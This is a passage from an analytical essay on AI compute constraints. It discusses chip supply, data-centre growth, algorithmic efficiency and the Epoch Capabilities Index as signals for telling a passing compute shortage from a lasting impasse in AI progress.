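The rest went to smaller AI companies, to cloud customers and to systems that choose advertisements and videos. In 2025 the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled, while OpenAI's quadrupled. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's first Colossus data centre and part of the second. It could afford this because its annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in three months.

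SemiAnalysis describes newer AI laboratories as long shut out of the best computing capacity, and CSIS expects universities and small companies to face higher prices and less access. These groups are in much the same position as the AI researchers of the 1970s, who could not afford the supercomputers that others used. Research at these laboratories, universities and companies may well have slowed, but the scores of the best models would not reflect that.

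Laboratories could also choose, to some extent, how to divide their compute between research and customers. Heim cited reports that about 60 percent of the compute at these companies went to research and development. A company short of compute could limit its subscribers' use at peak hours, which would annoy them, rather than cancel experiments.

Better methods of serving models probably helped as well. Parekh reports that between late August and late November the rent for Nvidia's B200 rose 48 percent while Anthropic's token prices fell 49 percent. If Anthropic's costs followed that rent and its profit margin stayed the same, each chip must have been producing

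1.48 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 2.9 times as many tokens

for the same work. This is likely to be an overestimate, because Anthropic has long-term contracts and may have accepted a lower margin.

The shortage may still have slowed progress. Whitfill and colleagues' figures imply that each doubling of compute lets AI complete tasks that are almost twice as long. If the laboratories would have had twice as much compute without the shortage, their models could have been considerably better, but nobody can observe the models they would have built.

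### How long the cushions could last

Epoch AI calculated how soon the laboratories would run out of other people's compute to buy. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20 percent of the world's supply and grow a third faster than the total:

share after t years = 20% × 1.33^t

They reach 40 percent in about two and a half years and more than 80 percent in five. But their largest rivals want more compute too. The five developers in the table together had somewhat less than half of the total at the end of 2025. If the compute of all five grew a third faster than the world's supply, they would have about 80 percent by the end of 2027.

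For their compute to keep growing fourfold a year after that, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI infrastructure every year, starting from about $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated growth across the whole economy. But it does not expect progress to stop, because even constant spending would add better chips to the stock each year.

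The compute now used for customers is a much smaller reserve. OpenAI used about half of its compute for customers in 2025, so it could double its research compute if it stopped serving them. At fourfold annual growth, that is only six months of growth. Anthropic, which uses a smaller share for customers, would gain even less, and both companies would lose the income that pays for their chips. They are more likely to face pressure to move compute from research to customers as they try to satisfy investors. Even so, if OpenAI's total compute quadrupled in a year while the share for research fell from a half to a quarter, its researchers would still have twice as much as before.

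Memory supply has the least room to grow. If data centres already use 50 to 70 percent of all memory chips, taking the rest from phones, computers and cars would increase their supply by about 40 to 100 percent. Those industries won't give up all their memory at any price, and the first of the large new factories will not open until the middle of 2027. Until then, AI developers will have to get much of their growth from chips and models that do more with each gigabyte.

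## Measurements that would show an impasse approaching

A company that can't get enough chips can't tell from that alone whether the shortage is temporary or the start of an impasse. High prices can occur in either case, so growth rates are more useful. The ones to track are those of computing power per dollar, the total computing power chip-makers sell, the size of the largest training runs and data centres, the compute needed for a given result, and the capabilities of the best models. Epoch AI publishes most of these figures, so one mistake in its databases could distort several of them.

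### Price-performance of AI chips

Epoch AI calculates price-performance from chip specifications, estimated prices and estimated sales. Its latest rate, an improvement of 49 percent a year, covers chips bought from 2023 to 2025, before most of the shortage. In a shortage, sellers can charge more for the same chip, so price-performance may stall even while engineers keep improving the designs. In an impasse, price-performance would barely improve even after new chips went on sale.

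Price-performance improves in jumps. From Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia's sales, the average price of one H100-equivalent was

first quarter of 2023: $2.7 billion ÷ 92,000 ≈ $29,400

third quarter of 2024: $23.1 billion ÷ 832,000 ≈ $27,700

The price fell by only 6 percent in a year and a half, because the H100 was Nvidia's main AI chip at both dates. The estimates use one price for each type of chip, so they leave out discounts and mark-ups. Over the same 18 months, the computing power Nvidia sold rose ninefold. Nvidia first sold the H100 in the third quarter of 2022 and its successor, the B200, in the fourth quarter of 2024, so a chip generation lasted a little over two years. Detecting a lasting slowdown therefore requires comparing one generation with the next.

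Figures for whole systems give a slower rate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year, while Epoch AI reports that their hardware costs doubled every year:

2.5 ÷ 2 = 1.25, or 25 percent a year

This figure covers a longer period than the 49 percent figure and measures speed with 16-bit numbers, so each can be compared only with its own earlier values.

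An accounting change could also look like a slowdown. Epoch AI has priced Google's TPUs at what Google pays its suppliers. Now that Google sells TPUs to companies such as Anthropic, Epoch AI plans to average the prices all customers pay. The measured price will probably rise, even though the chips are the same.

### Computing power sold each quarter

Juniewicz and You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it had grown roughly sixfold, as developers rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

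Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI cautions that the evidence is not statistically significant. Any slowdown may also reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet recorded sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026. There have been only about ten quarters since the start of 2024, and single quarters vary widely. Sales growth of 2.5-fold a year is about 26 percent a quarter, but *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Somala and You, 2026) estimates that Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, doubled the computing power it shipped in a single quarter of 2026. It shipped about 65 percent more chips, and the average chip was more powerful.

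Quarterly sales show a slowdown much sooner than the total stock of chips does. If sales have been growing 2.5-fold a year for a long time, the latest quarter accounts for about a fifth of all the computing power ever sold. Suppose sales then freeze at that level and nobody retires old chips:

| Year after sales freeze | Growth in total stock |
|---|---|
| First | 82% |
| Second | 45% |
| Third | 31% |

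An analyst who watched only the stock would still see rapid growth a year after chip-makers had stopped expanding.

In an impasse, sales of computing power would level off while buyers were still willing to pay high prices, whereas in a passing shortage they keep growing as fast as factories allow.

### The largest training runs and data centres

The size of the largest training run used to be the standard measure of growth in AI compute. In mid-2026 the largest run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4's, from July 2025. If growth had continued at its usual rate, probably fourfold to sixfold a year, the largest run would have reached 2 to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then.

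A smaller record training run is weak evidence of a slowdown, because developers may have kept larger runs secret or preferred to use their chips for experiments. It would be a worse sign if they had tried to train something larger and could not get the hardware.

Data centres are hard to hide, so Epoch AI can estimate their capacity from satellite images, permits and company statements. It finds that the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. The trend is based on only ten record sizes, and when Epoch AI varied the estimates at random to allow for errors, most of the results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold annual growth.

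The record for computing power at a single site will probably rise little for more than a year. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2, which it put at 1.1 million H100-equivalents, until the second half of 2027. It then expects a site at Cedar Rapids to reach 3.5 million in November 2027 and Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. The industry will probably keep building in the meantime, since Epoch AI's schedule had three other sites reaching about a million by November 2026.

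The pause will mean little unless the sites planned for late 2027 fail to open. Construction delays of a few months would fit a shortage of power or memory. Cancelled sites, or finished buildings that developers could not fill with chips, would be a much more serious sign.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* provides a longer-term yardstick. If the trends it measured continue, the leading machine of 2030 will perform 2 × 10²² operations a second with 16-bit numbers, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts. That is the speed of about 20 million H100s. To reach that speed from Colossus 2, the record for computing speed has to grow by a factor of 2 to 2.5 a year.

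### Compute needed to reach a fixed capability

Developers can make up for slower hardware growth by getting the same result with less compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute needed falls to a third each year. Analysts can check this roughly by finding an older model and a newer one whose training compute is known. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and scored 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. DeepSeek's V3 used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, came out 21 months later and scored 133, according to Epoch AI. The yearly gain in efficiency was at least

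(20 ÷ 3.3)^(12 ÷ 21) ≈ 2.8-fold

and somewhat more if one allows for V3's higher score. One pair of models can't establish a trend, and GPT-4's compute is an outside estimate, but the result is close to the threefold figure.

Results from small models suggest something similar. In April 2026 a version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 that uses about 3 billion weights for each token scored 145. OpenAI's o1 had set the record sixteen months earlier with 143. However, small models often rely on distillation, which trains them on the outputs of a larger model. Part of this gain therefore depends on somebody having paid for the larger model first, and the gain would shrink if nobody could pay for one.

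The price of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls much faster than the compute needed to train it. Epoch AI reports that this price has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. That range is too wide to reveal a slowdown, and prices also depend on competition, profit margins and the cost of chips. Even so, it is mildly reassuring that developers can still cut prices. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its record-setting model costs less than its predecessor and produces output up to 30 percent faster.

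During a temporary shortage, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance should keep falling, perhaps faster than before, because scarce chips make efficiency more valuable. If that decline became much slower for several years while hardware growth was also slowing, researchers would be running out of substitutes for additional hardware.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The most direct measurement is how fast the best models improve. Any single test is a poor guide, because models score near zero on it for years, improve quickly and then reach the top. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many tests into one scale. The usual way to do this is to give each model a capability, C, and each test a difficulty, D, and choose the values that best fit all the known scores:

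expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Here *a* sets how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 percent. Since many models take several of the same tests, the calculation can place a model from 2023 and one from 2026 on the same scale even if they have few tests in common. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

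| Date | Record-setting model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 127 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 137 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 |

Epoch AI draws a straight line through the scores of models that set a record on release. The line rises by about 14 points a year for reasoning models, which began with o1-mini, and by 6 points a year for earlier models. Extended to 9 November 2026, it reaches about 168. Claude Fable 5.2, released that day, scored 174, which beat GPT-6 Astra's record of 169 and was about five months ahead of the trend. AI systems' growing share of AI research might be speeding up progress, but Epoch AI points out that Fable 5.2 is only one data point.

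The index also makes it possible to estimate roughly how much a slowdown in hardware would matter. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about seven points. If tripling the training compute adds the same amount, then

points per year = 7 × log(yearly growth in effective compute) ÷ log(3)

The table applies this to Genewein and colleagues' growth rates. In the last two rows, algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume.

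| What happens | Yearly growth in effective compute | Yearly rise in the index |
|---|---|---|
| Recent trends continue | 11-fold | 15 points |
| Spending stops growing, algorithms improve as before | 4.5-fold | 10 points |
| Spending stops growing, algorithmic progress slows too | 2.1-fold | 5 points |
| The same, and price-performance improves by only 10 percent a year | 1.2-fold | 1 point |

The first row is close to the observed 14 points. In the third, progress would be almost as fast as it was just before reasoning models appeared, which few people would call an impasse. The index nearly flattens only in the last row, where chip performance per dollar also stops improving much. The conversion is crude, because the number of points gained from each tripling of training compute has not been constant. Training compute was also growing quickly in 2023 and 2024, when the index rose by only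 6 points a year.

Relying on one index is risky, and a slowdown would be more convincing if it appeared in several measures. In an April 2026 report, Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in four measures, including its own index, METR's time horizon and a combination of mathematics tests. The index and some of the others began rising faster when reasoning models arrived.

### A combined rule

Rents, lead times and company finances help explain why the growth rates change. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 forecast that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

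| Signal | Latest reading | In a passing shortage | In an impasse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance of AI chips | Up 49% a year, 2023–2025 | May pause, then improves with the next generation | Hardly improves from one generation to the next |
| Computing power sold per quarter | Up 2.5-fold a year since 2024 | Keeps growing, but more slowly than demand | Levels off while buyers still want more |
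| Largest known training run | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 2025 | May pause while developers use chips for other things | Stays the same because developers can't get the hardware for more |
| Largest data centre | Record up 3.3-fold a year, with a pause expected until late 2027 | Larger sites open late | Developers cancel larger sites or can't fill them |
| Compute for a fixed capability | Falls to about a third each year | Keeps falling | Falls much more slowly |
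| Epoch Capabilities Index | 174, rising about 14 points a year | Keeps most of its slope | Stays nearly flat for longer than a chip generation |
| Chip rents | H200 at $6.53 an hour, with some other rents falling | Rise, then fall as new supply arrives | Stay high for years, unless demand collapses |
| Lead times | 1–2 years for a data centre, 4–5 for a cutting-edge chip factory | New capacity arrives late but relieves the shortage | New capacity arrives and adds little |
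| Cash flow of large cloud companies | Capital spending overtaking cash from operations | Revenue catches up, or lenders cover the difference | Companies stop increasing their spending |

No organisation has published a rule for combining these signals. The following one is an inference from the definition of an impasse and the evidence above, and nobody has tested it. An impasse is likely if

1. price-performance, the computing power sold per quarter and the efficiency of algorithms all improve much more slowly than before, and
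2. the best models' capability then stays nearly flat for longer than one chip generation, or a little over two years.

The first condition requires all three slowdowns because developers can partly replace one source of growth with another. If chips stop getting cheaper, companies can buy more of them, and if they can't buy more, better algorithms still help. The second condition requires a long wait because scores are uncertain and progress is uneven.

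By this rule, 2026 was a year of shortage. Chip rental prices rose and developers rationed their services, but the computing power sold each quarter kept growing quickly. The record on the index also rose much faster than the trend, from 155 in December 2025 to 174 in November 2026.

Now imagine a different situation in 2028. Price-performance improves by only 10 percent a year, the computing power sold per quarter also grows by 10 percent, and the efficiency of algorithms grows 1.2-fold a year instead of threefold. Rents stay high, so customers evidently still want more. If training compute grows as slowly as sales, effective compute grows by

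1.1 × 1.2 = 1.32-fold a year

and the formula above gives a rise of about 1.8 points a year. After 27 months, the record has risen by 4 points instead of more than 30.

An observer would see the three slowdowns in the first year, but could not yet call them an impasse. Epoch AI's margin of error for a leading model's score is about three points either way, so a rise of two points in a year can't be distinguished from no rise. A year without a clear improvement has also happened before. GPT-4 set a record in March 2023, and it took almost a year for Claude 3 Opus to beat it by 0.3 points. The rule would not have raised an alarm then, because sales of computing power were growing sixfold a year and the flat period was shorter than a chip generation.

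The rule would miss a stall like the one Moravec described, in which computers became far better value but AI researchers could not afford faster ones. Tracking laboratories' spending could help detect such a stall. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If those budgets stopped growing while chips continued to improve, any resulting stall would be due to a lack of money rather than the limits of the technology.

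### How the signals could mislead

A pause between chip generations can affect several signals at once. Sales may fall as customers wait for a better chip. The old chip's price-performance stays flat, and developers put off their largest training runs until the new hardware arrives. These changes could all happen within a year and reverse in the next.

Sales measured in H100-equivalents can also understate the capacity customers are getting, as they did for AI agent workloads in Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026). They will understate it more if future chips improve mainly in memory and interconnect.

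Saturated tests cause trouble for the index. According to the formula, a model that answers every question correctly would need infinite capability, so the calculation has to replace a score of 100 percent with something lower. The choice matters:

a × (C − D) = log(99 ÷ 1) ≈ 4.6 for a score of 99%

a × (C − D) = log(999 ÷ 1) ≈ 6.9 for a score of 99.9%

(These are natural logarithms.) With the higher figure, the model appears to be 1.5 times as far above the test's difficulty. In November 2026 Epoch AI changed its statistical method, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. But Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, reported that the choice of clipping value affects the new version's results. If the best models reached the top of most tests, the index could flatten or become unreliable while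 they were still improving, and Epoch AI would have to add harder tests to detect the improvement.

A high score also doesn't guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, not even the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. Models could therefore become more useful while the index is flat, or fail to do so while it rises.

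The timing of releases can create the impression of a slowdown. Many people were disappointed by GPT-5, which Epoch AI attributes to more frequent releases rather than slower progress. GPT-5 scored only 2.5 points more than OpenAI's o3-pro, but it came out just 58 days later:

2.5 × 365 ÷ 58 ≈ 16 points a year

That is slightly faster than the trend. The sensible comparison is between the best models available a year or more apart.

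Developers also leave some models unreleased. According to Globaia's summary of an assessment of Anthropic that METR published in November 2026, METR's estimate of recent progress was higher than Anthropic's own published figure, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. A public index could therefore stay flat while progress continued inside the laboratories. METR saw no clear bottleneck in compute, algorithms or data over the next 12 months, though its view changed several times during the assessment. Outsiders can't check this judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

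Secrecy about compute forces analysts to estimate it indirectly. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, the group estimates OpenAI's computing speed from its electrical power, assuming that the chips OpenAI adds each year match the mix Nvidia sold. If OpenAI received the newest chips earlier than other customers, this method would underestimate its compute. As of March 2026, the data-centre records covered only 26 percent of the world's AI computing power, although they include most of the largest sites.

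Regulation can slow measured AI progress even without a hardware shortage. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* reports that American export controls made Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 temporarily unavailable. When it returned, stricter filters sent some requests to an older model, and Fable 5 scored about 10 points lower on one benchmark than it had in June. Governments could cause a much longer plateau in measured progress by requiring approval before developers release new models. Analysts would then need to know what the unreleased models could do.

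Weak demand and a failure of supply would both reduce chip sales, but they would have opposite effects on prices. If sales level off while rents rise and queues lengthen, suppliers can't keep up. If rents fall instead and companies try to offload capacity they don't need, customers have lost interest or run out of money. Weak demand could still slow AI research severely, but cheap chips would be available to anyone who wanted to resume it.
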